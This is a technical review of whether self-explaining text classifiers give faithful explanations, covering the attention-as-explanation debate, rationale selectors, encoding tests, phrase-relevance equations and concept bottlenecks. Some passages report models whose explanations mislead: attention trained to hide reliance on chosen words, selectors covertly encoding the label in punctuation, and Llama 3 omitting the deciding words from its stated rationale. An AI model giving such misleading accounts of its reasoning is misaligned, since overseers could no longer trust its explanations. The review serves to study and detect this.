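Sceptics want every self-explaining classifier to undergo a check such as a deletion test, which the LEXplain paper does not include. A model can label texts accurately while the reasons it displays point to the wrong words or carry little information about how it chose the label, so measuring accuracy does not detect the problem. The best-studied examples are attention weights and models that first select a few words and then predict the label from those words alone.

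### Attention weights as reasons

Attention looks like a natural built-in explanation because the classifier computes a weight for each word and uses the weights to predict its label. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether the words with high weights are responsible for the prediction. They worked mainly with recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, the general type that Zou and colleagues guided with a sentiment lexicon.

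"Attention is not Explanation" first compared the ranking of words by attention with other rankings of the same words, including one based on gradients. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Across seven text classification datasets, the average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from only 0.08 to 0.47. It rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 when a simple layer that handles each word separately replaced the recurrent network.

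Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of a trained network. For a hostile film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the network attended strongly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. A different set of weights, concentrated on "was", also produced 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by 0.006. The two heat-maps would lead readers to attribute the same prediction to different words. Such alternatives existed for many texts. The main exception was hospital notes on diabetic patients, where a few words determine the prediction and moving attention away from them did change it.

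In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. They set some weights to zero in trained classifiers and scaled up the rest. In networks that attend to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that the ranking is correct. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither removal changed the predicted label.

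They also removed items from the top of the ranking down until the label changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. For every network that mixes context into its word vectors, the texts on which ranking by gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which ranking by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks without such mixing, the label changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients, or better.

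Both papers therefore suggest that context mixing is the cause, since the vector at "was" may also carry the evidence from "waste". Encoders such as BERT also mix context, across many layers, but neither paper tested them.

### More than one explanation for a prediction

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parts trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and searched for new weights separately for each text. The average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers while preserving only one output, and its success is hardly surprising. Attention could also be one of several explanations, so finding a second one doesn't make the first false.

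"Attention is not not Explanation" also points out that learned attention barely helps on some of the datasets. On news topics, a network with the same fixed weight on every word reached an F1 of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. When the weights matter so little, rearranging them proves little about whether attention explains a model's predictions. The difference was larger on the diabetes dataset, 0.706 against 0.775.

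For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to give the same outputs as the first while attending to different words. Its loss for each text is

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term is the distance between the two networks' output probabilities, and the second is the divergence between their attention weights. Training keeps the first small and makes the second large, and λ sets the balance. Because one set of learned parameters must work for all texts, the alternative attention weights were usually less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, but they were still very different from the original. One network for IMDB had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, while the average divergence between their attention weights was 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69.

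Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave various sets of weights to a much simpler classifier that reads each word without its context. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help it. The figures are F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
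| From the ordinary network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Ordinary attention helped most on three of the four datasets and was practically level on the fourth, so it learns something about which words matter for the task. This is the best evidence for the defenders. But the last row supports the sceptics. The second IMDB network classified reviews as accurately as the original, so measuring accuracy could not have revealed that its attention was a worse guide to informative words than no guidance at all.

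Such a network was trained to mislead, and other researchers, whose work Jain and colleagues cite, have likewise trained attention to hide a model's reliance on chosen words. But ordinary training can have a similar result. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied tasks in which only a small part of the input determines the label, and found that training produced attention models that were accurate but not interpretable. Encouraging the model to concentrate its attention on fewer parts of the input helped.

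Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" should hesitate. Their disagreement with Jain and Wallace is largely about what an explanation has to be. Alternative weights are a serious objection if an explanation has to identify what drove the prediction, but not if it only has to be plausible. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides argued mainly from experiments, and that later work has found that the answer depends on the task.

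More recent work treats attention as a source of guesses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that patterns in the weights must be confirmed by ablation, which means disabling part of the model and observing the effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows why, in a test where a language model was told not to use a particular word. At the moment of decision, the share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model went on to use the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases, so these weights alone could not have shown whether the model would obey.

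### Selecting the words before predicting

A more drastic solution is to give the classifier only its explanation as input. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, divided the work between two networks. A *selector* reads the full text and chooses which words to keep. A *predictor* makes the prediction from those words alone. Both networks learn from ordinary labelled data, without rationales marked by people.

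Their main data were beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and so on, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Write z_t = 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it doesn't, y for the reviewer's rating and ŷ for the predictor's. The loss is

L = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises each selected word, and the third penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. Suppose λ₁ is 0.01, λ₂ is 0.02, and the predictor gives 0.8 where the reviewer gave 0.9. The prediction error adds 0.01. Selecting "huge tan head" from the middle of a sentence adds 0.03 for the words and 0.04 for the two switches, for a total of 0.08. Selecting three words from different places would require six switches and raise the total to 0.16.

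For appearance, 96.3 per cent of the selected words came from sentences that people had assigned to that aspect, compared with 80.6 per cent for an attention-based model. For smell, the figures were 95.1 and 88.4 per cent. These figures measure plausibility fairly leniently, because any word in the right sentence counts.

The design is attractive because it guarantees that the predictor receives only the selected words. If the selector passes on only "the biggest idiot", the word "planet" cannot affect the predictor directly, however complicated the predictor is. Attention and SelfExplain's phrase scores offer no such guarantee, because in both cases the classifier can draw on the whole text.

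Training the two networks together is difficult, however. Each word is either in or out, so training can't change a selection slightly and measure the effect on the loss. Instead, it tries random selections and reinforces those that lead to a low loss, which makes the results erratic. FRESH, the pipeline behind the retrained-classifier test, avoids this problem by training the parts separately and using attention or gradient scores to choose the words. Jain and Wallace designed it with Wiegreffe and Pinter, who had been on the other side of the attention dispute.

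The next table compares FRESH with Lei and colleagues' joint training, taking the better way of choosing words for each. The scores are macro F1, averaged over five runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets. Selections are limited to between 10 and 30 per cent of the text:

| Dataset | Full text | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
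| AG News | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Medical trial abstracts | 0.73 | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Long film reviews | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) |
| Reading comprehension | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |

Separate training did better than joint training on four of five datasets. On long film reviews, it scored only a point lower than a classifier that saw the full text, so hiding most of a text need not reduce performance much. On SST, joint training ranged from worse than guessing to better than FRESH, depending on the random starting point.

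The guarantee covers only the predictor, though, because the selector reads the full text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot readily show why the selector chose a particular rationale, or how the predictor uses it.

### How the selector can give the label away

A selector could use the whole of the restaurant review "The soup was cold, and the waiter was rude." to classify it as negative, then pass only the full stop to the predictor. For positive reviews, it could pass only a comma. During training, the predictor would learn that a full stop means "negative" and a comma means "positive", and from then on its predictions would nearly always be right.

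Every part of the guarantee holds here. The predictor received only the full stop, and the full stop determined its output. But the system called the review negative because of the words "cold" and "rude", which the explanation omits. The loss doesn't prevent this and even favors it, because it penalizes one punctuation mark less than a phrase. A new classifier trained on these explanations would learn the code as easily as the first predictor did.

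Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, called this failure *degeneration* and looked for it in practice. When they trained Lei and colleagues' system on reviews of beers' appearance and allowed only very short selections, it tended to choose colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so a colour word is almost always available. Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colours to signal positive reviews and others to signal negative ones. The system's accuracy was 76.4 per cent, against 82.3 per cent for a classifier that read the full text. On their own, these results are weak evidence of a code, since drinkers might really prefer some colours to others.

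A second experiment is more convincing. Yu and colleagues gave the selector an extra input, the label that another classifier had predicted from the full text. This should improve accuracy, but it also makes signalling easy, because the selector now has the answer and only needs to pass it on. They then checked how well a further predictor could do with the words that the selector had left out. Selections averaged eight words, and the accuracies are in per cent:

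| Selection method | From selected words | From words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Lei and colleagues, with adversary | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector given the label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Selector given the label, with adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Using only the rationales from the selector that had the label, the predictor was right 87.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as with the full text (87.1). Accuracy was still 85.8 per cent when those words were removed from the reviews, compared with 83.1 when random words were removed. If the selected words had carried the evidence in the ordinary way, removing them should have lowered accuracy more than removing random words. The most likely explanation is that the selector's choice of words encoded the label.

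### An adversary that reads the leftovers

The adversary in the table is Yu and colleagues' remedy. It is a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out, and the selector's training penalises it when the adversary succeeds. With L_p for the predictor's loss and L_c for the adversary's, the penalty is

L_gap = max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

It disappears once the adversary's loss exceeds the predictor's by the margin h. In the restaurant review, an adversary would receive "cold" and "rude" and easily predict the label correctly, so the selector would have to include those words.

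The adversary lowered accuracy on the unselected words from 85.8 to 73.6 per cent, while accuracy on the selected words fell by less than two points. On longer reviews that cover several aspects of a beer, the share of selected words that matched human markings rose from 68.4 to 85.7 per cent for the selector given the label. People who guessed the sentiment from the unselected words were right 58.0 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for the words left over from Lei and colleagues' selections, where chance would be 50 per cent.

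That is a real improvement, but 73.6 per cent is still far above chance, so much of the evidence stays outside the rationale. On the task of finding similar questions on a computer help forum, the remedy barely worked for the selector given the label. The selected words scored 48.55 on a measure of ranking quality, and the leftovers 48.37. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to their training schedule and partly to the large number of informative words in each question. The adversary also does not strictly rule out a code. A selector could pass on "cold", "rude" and the full stop, and the predictor could still base its prediction on the full stop.

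Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that failures of highlighted words show a flaw in the idea of faithfulness itself, which they call vague and incomplete. People who see highlighted words assume a certain causal chain from those words to the decision, so an explanation can describe a different chain accurately and still mislead them. In the full stop example, the reader assumes that the words came first and the label followed, when in fact the selector settled the label and then chose the word. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for "aligned" faithfulness, meaning that the model's causal chain should also match the one people read into the explanation. To achieve this, they propose a different order of steps and implement it with contrastive explanations, which address why the model chose one label and not another.

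*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that selection can lead to spurious correlations even in clean datasets, so removing misleading cues from the training data is not enough. For example, full stops are equally common in positive and negative restaurant reviews, and only the selector's choices tie them to a label. One experiment uses randomly selected patterns of words from reviews of beer aroma to compare a predictor trained on such patterns with one that was trained on full texts and then given the same patterns. A predictor trained on full texts has had no chance to learn a code, so the comparison can help reveal one, although short fragments also differ from the texts it was trained on.

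### Testing for an encoded label

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the problem into a precise definition. An explanation consists of certain words and of the fact that the selector chose them. It *encodes* the label if the second fact adds information about the label that the words don't provide:

P(label | the words, and the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | the words)

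In the restaurant example, suppose half the reviews are negative and every review contains a full stop. The probability of "negative" is still 0.5 given that a review contains a full stop, but it rises to nearly 1 once we know that the selector chose the full stop. Puli and colleagues describe an explanation that doesn't encode as "what you see is what you get", because the words in it account for all of its predictive power.

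A selector can encode the label in a meaningful word as well as in a meaningless symbol. Take the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector could use "not great" to predict that the review is negative, then highlight "terrible", the stronger word. The explanation would look excellent, but "terrible" describes the day. Puli and colleagues cite an odder code from earlier work, in which some methods explained the label of a handwritten digit with a single black background pixel that predicted the digit more than 90 per cent of the time.

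Another kind of encoding leaves out the words that determine which other words matter. Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3 on artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model for the sentiment towards the film and told it to list every word it had relied on. For this example, Llama 3 selected only "hollow" with the first ending and only "resplendent" with the second. In more than 70 per cent of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but omitted the ending, which determined which adjective applied.

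The definition shows that the explanation leaves out the review's ending. Suppose half the reviews have the reversed ending and each adjective is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other. A reader who knows only that "hollow" is in the second position should put the probability of a negative review at 0.75, because "hollow" describes the film half the time, and the other adjective, which is bad half the time, describes it in the remaining cases. Once the reader knows that Llama 3 selected "hollow", the probability is close to 1. The difference comes from the ending.

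Puli and colleagues' test for encoding, STRIPE-X, combines two quantities:

STRIPE-X = (how well the words alone predict the label) − α × (how much the selector's choice adds)

Training a predictor on random subsets of the input gives an estimate of the first quantity, because the predictor can't learn the selector's code. The second quantity is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. With α set to 20, even a little encoding lowers the score sharply. When two labels are equally common, an explanation without encoding scores at least −0.69, the score for guessing. Llama 3's explanations scored −2.78. The test relies on trained models to estimate both quantities, so a poor estimate can make a sound explanation fail or a bad one pass.

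STRIPE-X also detected encoding in REAL-X, a method that learns to select parts of an input and was not deliberately built to encode. Puli and colleagues let REAL-X select one quarter of an image in which a patch of colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. It always selected the relevant picture and never the colour. A complete explanation needed both, which the one-quarter limit made impossible. Limits on length, which make explanations readable, can therefore encourage encoding.

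The same difficulty probably extends to FRESH. Separate training removes the incentive for a code, because the model that scores the words is not rewarded for helping the predictor. But that model still reads the whole text. If it ranked "hollow" first and "reverse the adjectives" below the cut-off, the predictor would receive only "hollow", without the sentence that had decided the choice. Most people would accept "hollow" as the reason for a negative label, not knowing that the label also depended on how the review ended.

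## Is the explanation part of the computation that makes the prediction?

Unlike a predictor that receives only selected words, SelfExplain and LEXplain read the whole text to label it, so whether their top phrases reflect the prediction depends on how the equations connect a phrase's score to the label. Guide Labs proposes five conditions for such a connection. It wrote them with its own model in mind, but they apply to any explanation that assigns scores:

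- *Nativeness*: whatever the explanation scores is part of the computation that produces the output.
- *Agreement*: the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the scored parts.
- *Validity*: training prepared the model for such alterations, so its response isn't just a reaction to strange input.
- *Interpretation*: the description that people see accurately describes what the scored part encodes.
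- *Coverage*: the scored parts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Nativeness, agreement and validity concern cause and effect inside the model, while interpretation and coverage concern what a reader can learn from the result. A model can meet all five conditions even if nobody understands most of its network, because the conditions apply only to the explanation it gives.

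Neither the SelfExplain paper nor the LEXplain paper tests its design in this way. The analysis below is inferred from their published equations.

### How SelfExplain ranks its phrases

In the equations of Rajagopal and colleagues, the model computes the label from the sentence vector u_S, while the local layer computes s_j with its own weights. The label calculation doesn't use the local layer's output. Deleting that layer from the trained model would leave every label probability unchanged, so the relevance scores fail the nativeness condition.

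The relevance score, r_j = l(c) − s_j(c), includes the main classifier's probability l(c) for the label c. But l(c) is the same for every phrase in a text, so it shifts all the scores equally. Once the main classifier has supplied the label to explain, the ranking of the phrases depends only on the local layer.

With two labels, the ranking is simpler still. Let w be the local layer's weights for label c minus its weights for the other label, and let σ be the function that turns a raw score into a probability. Then

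s_j(c) = σ( w·g(u_j) − w·g(u_S) + b )

The term with the sentence vector, w·g(u_S), is also the same for every phrase, so the order of the phrases depends only on w·g(u_j), a score that the layer computes from the phrase's own vector. In the invented example "the plot falls flat", w is (1, −2). "The plot" scores 0.8, "falls flat" −2.1 and "flat" −3.0. The lowest score gives the highest relevance, so "flat" comes first. A different sentence vector would shift all three raw scores by the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

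So on a two-label task, which includes SST-2 and both of LEXplain's toxicity datasets, the subtraction that is supposed to represent the phrase's absence has no effect on which phrase the user sees. The local layer is in effect a second, small classifier that grades phrases. Its grades may be sensible, but the calculation never observes how the main classifier responds to a missing phrase. (With three or more labels, the sentence vector can change the order.)

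### What subtracting a phrase vector leaves behind

The encoder builds the sentence vector over many layers, and nothing in training makes it the sum of its phrase vectors. Subtracting a phrase vector therefore doesn't necessarily leave a vector for the rest of the sentence.

The phrase vectors have the opposite problem, because the encoder has already mixed the rest of the sentence into them. If an encoder mixed so thoroughly that every token ended up with the same vector, every phrase would get the same relevance score, even though deleting "the biggest idiot" could still change the label. Real encoders don't go that far, but the same mixing made attention weights hard to interpret, and averaging a few neighbouring vectors doesn't undo it.

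This also casts doubt on the interpretation condition, because the score belongs to a vector that may represent much more than the displayed words. The coverage condition fails more clearly, because the scores don't add up to the label's probability and SelfExplain doesn't report how much of the prediction its phrases leave unexplained.

In LEXplain, Ahia and colleagues reverse SelfExplain's subtraction, writing g(u_S) − g(u_j), and omit the layer's weights from their formulas. If the local layer has its own weights, as in SelfExplain's equations, the direction makes no difference, because training can reverse the sign of the weights. If it shares the main classifier's weights, the direction matters. On a two-label task, LEXplain's version would rank first the phrase whose vector the main classifier would score highest for the label, while SelfExplain's version would rank that phrase last.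 Shared weights would tie the ranking more closely to the classifier, though the label still wouldn't depend on the ranking. LEXplain's equations are compatible with either separate or shared weights.

### What the training losses require

SelfExplain's local loss trains the "phrase-absent" distributions s_j, in a weighted sum, towards the correct label. There are at least two ways to satisfy this loss, and they rank the phrases in opposite orders. Suppose each vector has a certain *strength* as evidence for "toxic". The local layer could learn to compute the sentence's strength minus the phrase's, or the phrase's strength minus the sentence's. The table uses invented strengths and a probability of 0.95 for the full text:

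| What the local layer computes | Strength: sentence | Strength: "the biggest idiot" | Strength: "on the planet" | Relevance: "the biggest idiot" | Relevance: "on the planet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence minus phrase | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22 | 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07 |
| Phrase minus sentence | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07 | 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22 |

In both rows every s_j favours "toxic", so the local loss is equally low. The insult is the stronger evidence in both rows, yet the planet fragment ranks first in the second. The local loss allows either arrangement, but the first is probably more common because the main loss trains the sentence vector to carry the label clearly. It is unknown whether SelfExplain's actual planet fragment came about in this way.

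LEXplain's lexicon loss, which pushes s_j towards 0.50 for phrases with a listed word, doesn't contain the label distribution l. A local layer with its own weights can therefore satisfy it without any change to the classifier. If a developer froze the encoder and the main classifier and trained only the local layer on this loss, the top phrase could change from "on the planet" to "the biggest idiot" while every label probability for every text stayed the same.

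An extreme solution is to set all the local layer's weights and constants to zero, which makes every s_j 0.50 and the lexicon loss zero. In a text with a 0.95 probability of being toxic, every phrase then gets a relevance score of 0.45, so the scores no longer distinguish between phrases. The local loss would be 0.69, but at 0.1, the largest weight Ahia and colleagues tried for it, this adds only 0.07 to the total. Training evidently didn't end up there, since listed words did move up LEXplain's rankings, but the lexicon loss by itself constrains the classifier very little.

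### The shared encoder, and an experiment that would settle the matter

Defenders of these systems can reasonably reply that nobody freezes the encoder in practice. All the layers use the encoder, so the local loss and the lexicon loss both change the vectors that the main classifier uses to compute the label. A loss that makes the vector for "the biggest idiot" stand out may well make the sentence vector depend more on those words. The labels from SelfExplain's local layer nearly always match the main classifier's. LEXplain's error rates also differ from SelfExplain's, most clearly in the false alarms on DWMW17, so the extra loss may have affected the predictions as well as the explanations.

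I think this makes some link between the explanation and the label likely, but it doesn't show that the relevance scores measure that link. Someone could train another layer on the same encoder to separate questions from statements, and we couldn't use its scores to explain why a post was labelled toxic. The changes in the error rates could partly be random variation between training runs. Even if the word list caused all of them, the classifier's top phrase might not be the reason for any particular label.

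A direct test would be to compare each relevance score with what happens when the phrase is gone. For every phrase j in every test text, delete the phrase, run the original classifier again, and calculate

d_j = l(c) for the full text − l(c) for the text without phrase j

If r_j measures what its definition implies, it should be close to d_j. Suppose the full sentence has a probability of 0.95 for "toxic", and LEXplain gives "the biggest idiot" a relevance of 0.45 and "on the planet" a relevance of 0.05. The scores are about right if the probability falls to 0.48 without the insult and to 0.93 without the planet phrase. If those probabilities are instead 0.90 and 0.60, LEXplain has scored the wrong phrase higher, even if its choice looks convincing.

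The comparison should include all the phrases, because a method could get the top one right and the others badly wrong. It should also account for phrase length, since removing five words usually changes the prediction more than removing one. Two useful baselines would be ranking phrases by length alone and putting any phrase with a listed word first. SelfExplain's small deletion experiment tested only the top phrase and did not compare the drop with the size of that phrase's score.

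Deleting a phrase can leave fragments that did not appear in the classifier's training data, which is a problem for the validity condition. Repeating the test with a neutral substitute for each phrase would help show whether the result depends on how the phrase is removed. If r_j still matched d_j closely, the scores would be useful in the way a good post-hoc explanation can be, despite failing the nativeness condition.

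### Sending the prediction through named concepts

Another solution is to redesign the classifier so that it computes the label from the explanation. In a *concept bottleneck*, the encoder's output goes into a layer that produces one number for each named concept, and a second layer computes the label from those numbers alone. Guide Labs credits Koh and colleagues with introducing this for classification in 2020. The final layer is usually linear, with the same weights for every input, so it is simpler than the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whose coefficients vary with the input.

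Suppose a toxicity classifier has three concepts. For "she is the biggest idiot on the planet", it might calculate:

| Concept | Degree present | Weight for "toxic" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Exaggeration | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Friendly joking | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Constant | | | −0.5 |
| Raw score | | | 2.2 |

A raw score of 2.2 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic" gives "toxic" a probability of 0.90. If a moderator decides that the sentence contains no insult and sets that concept to 0, the raw score for "toxic" falls by 2.7 to −0.5, and the probability falls to 0.38. The contributions predict the effect of the edit exactly, so the design meets both nativeness and agreement. SelfExplain offers no similar control, because changing a phrase's relevance score does not change the label.

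The guarantee covers edits to the concepts, not edits to the text. Deleting the word "idiot" gives the encoder a different sentence, which could change the values of all three concepts at once. The table also doesn't explain why the encoder assigned the insult concept a value of 0.9, and most of the computation takes place in the encoder.

Training a concept bottleneck requires a list of concepts and a value for each one in every training text. Language models have made both easier to obtain. Guide Labs notes that Chung-En Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT in 2025 to define concepts for film reviews, Yelp reviews and news topics. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to propose concepts for sorting news articles by section. They set the concept values by measuring how similar each article's abstract and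 photograph were to each concept's name. Their basic bottleneck was 98.1 per cent accurate, compared with 98.5 per cent for the same encoder without one.

### Steerling-8B and the exact sum

Steerling-8B uses named concepts on a much larger scale. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then merged about 14 million distinct tags into a library of over 33,000 concepts. These range from broad themes such as politics to features of style such as sarcasm. A second model then marked the concepts in about 11 billion passages of training text.

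For each token, the network produces a vector h that would ordinarily go straight to the output layer. The concept layer splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, and u is a weighted sum of vectors for concepts that the model learned without names. The residual ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the raw score of each possible output word splits in the same way:

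score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

As Guide Labs stresses, this decomposition is exact, but it would be exact even with useless concepts, because ε is defined as h − k − u. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on how much of the score comes from meaningful concepts. If the score for a word is 5.0, the parts might be 3.0 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the residual. With random concept vectors, they might be −1.0, 0.3 and 5.7, which also add up to 5.0.

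The equations also imply something Guide Labs doesn't discuss: a developer could skip the concept layer in an ordinary run and get the same output, because the three parts always add up to h again. The same was true of SelfExplain's local layer. The two designs differ in training and editing. During training, Guide Labs randomly dropped the residual and often replaced the predicted concept values with the annotated ones, which pushed the model to make predictions from the concept parts. If someone changes a named concept's value and keeps the other parts fixed, the output scores change by exactly the amount the decomposition gives, whereas no edit to SelfExplain's phrase scores has this effect.

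Guide Labs measures coverage by adding the absolute sizes of the named and unnamed parts and dividing by the total for those two and the residual. In the first example above, this gives (3.0 + 1.5) / 5.0, or 0.90. Steerling-8B's average is 0.876. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and the model has about three times as many unnamed ones, so a reader can't tell how much of a typical prediction comes from named concepts. Dropping the residual would have raised coverage to 1, but removing it in a smaller trial hurt performance enough that Guide Labs kept the residual.

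Some evidence bears on the interpretation condition. People rated how well various names fitted lists of words characteristic of each concept, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and two kinds of deliberately wrong but related names 2.72 and 2.08, which supports the library. For the trained model, a language model rated how well each concept's name fitted the output words that the concept promotes most, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

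Steering was less successful at first. Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the network's earlier layers, which should make the generated text express that concept. Unlike an edit at the last layer, this edit has to pass through the rest of the network, so its effect isn't guaranteed. A checkpoint from late in pretraining scored 1.07 out of 2 for expressing the chosen concept, slightly more than the 0.91 it scored when the prompt named and described the concept. But its writing quality scored only 0.97 out of 2, compared with 1.59 for prompting, and about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the model was steered. Guide Labs says this happened because the model had not been trained with such edits, which is a failure of the validity condition. It added a steering phase to the next stage of training.

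This structure reduced Steerling-8B's performance fairly little. But the model chooses among about 100,000 output tokens, so it is much harder to check than a classifier with two labels and a few dozen concepts.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

Even a perfect bottleneck of named concepts can mislead, because a concept's name doesn't control what its value encodes. Suppose a film-review classifier has the concept "discusses the plot", and every review in the data discusses it. The value should always be 1, which wouldn't help predict sentiment. But training rewards the network for correct labels as well as correct concepts, so it might learn to output 0.95 for positive reviews and 0.85 for negative ones, both close enough to 1 to count as correct. If the final layer calculates 20 × value − 18, the raw scores are 1 and −1, and the classifier gets every label right.

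A reader who sees "discusses the plot: 0.95" next to a positive label would conclude that plot discussion counts in a film's favour. The model uses this concept to compute the label, and changing its value has exactly the stated effect, but the concept's description is wrong. Researchers call this *leakage*. It closely resembles the selector that signalled a label with a comma or a full stop. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender.

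Moreau and colleagues measure two kinds of leakage. *Task leakage* occurs when a concept's predicted value reveals more about the label than its true value does. For concept i, with true value c_i, predicted value ĉ_i and label y, they calculate

leakage_i = max( 0, [ I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y) ] / H(y) )

I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. If half the film reviews are positive, H(y) is one bit. The true value of "discusses the plot" is always 1, so it provides 0 bits about the label. The predicted value fully reveals the label, so it provides one bit, and the leakage is 1, the maximum. *Inter-concept leakage* is similar, but the extra information is about other concepts. For example, an "exaggeration" score might also reveal whether the text contains an insult.

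Moreau and colleagues found that concepts their news classifier detected poorly had more task leakage than those it detected well, and that the two kinds of leakage tended to occur together. They therefore add a penalty on task leakage to the training loss and replace the linear final layer with one that learns a separate curve for each concept's effect on each label. They report that these changes greatly reduce leakage while roughly matching the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, including on text-only datasets.

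The measure depends heavily on the values it treats as true. Here they are similarity scores from other models, which will sometimes miss a concept that is present. A network that detected the concept more accurately than the scores it was trained on could therefore provide more information about the label, and the formula would wrongly count this as leakage.

### Is leakage always bad?

Moreau and colleagues hold the usual view that leakage makes explanations unfaithful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are almost never complete. If nobody listed "scales" as a concept, for example, a classifier without leakage loses that information and can't recognise reptiles reliably. The drop in accuracy is clearest in independent training of a bottleneck, which fits the final layer to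 the true concept values so that it can't learn to exploit leaks.

The proposed alternative is *benign leakage*, which requires two things. The model must preserve the information about the label that the named concepts lack, and it must keep each concept's own information in a known place, so that a person can correct the concept without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss:

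L_int = average of −log P( y | the text, with every named concept set to its true value )

The term trains the model to predict the right label after all its concepts have been corrected. This encourages the model to use the corrected values for the information they contain, and the unnamed information only for what those values leave out. The term had an effect even on a network that had not been trained to recognise concepts. When 22 of its internal numbers were overwritten with true concept values during training, those numbers came to track the concepts fairly well on their own.

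The main experiments classify photographs of birds by species, using a deliberately incomplete list of 22 concepts. One model had an additional 500 unnamed numbers through which information could leak. With a heavy weight on L_int, its accuracy was 73.3 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for a bottleneck trained to avoid leakage. It recognised the named concepts about as well as the bottleneck did, and correcting them improved its predictions. Without L_int, some leaky models barely responded to corrections.

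Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights behind each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of them with the bottleneck that avoided leakage, nearly as many as two versions of that bottleneck shared with each other (4.45). Without L_int, the figure was 2.01. This suggests that the leaky model still uses the named concepts in much the same way. It doesn't show how much those concepts matter in total, because 500 small contributions can easily outweigh five large ones. A reader who sees only the 22 named concepts won't find the source of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

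The defence seems weakest on this point. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions, even if the model has no leakage. That is true if the aim is to explain why a bird belongs to a species. But if the final layer receives only the 22 concepts, they fully account for what that layer predicts, including its many mistakes. A faithful explanation needs to account for the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

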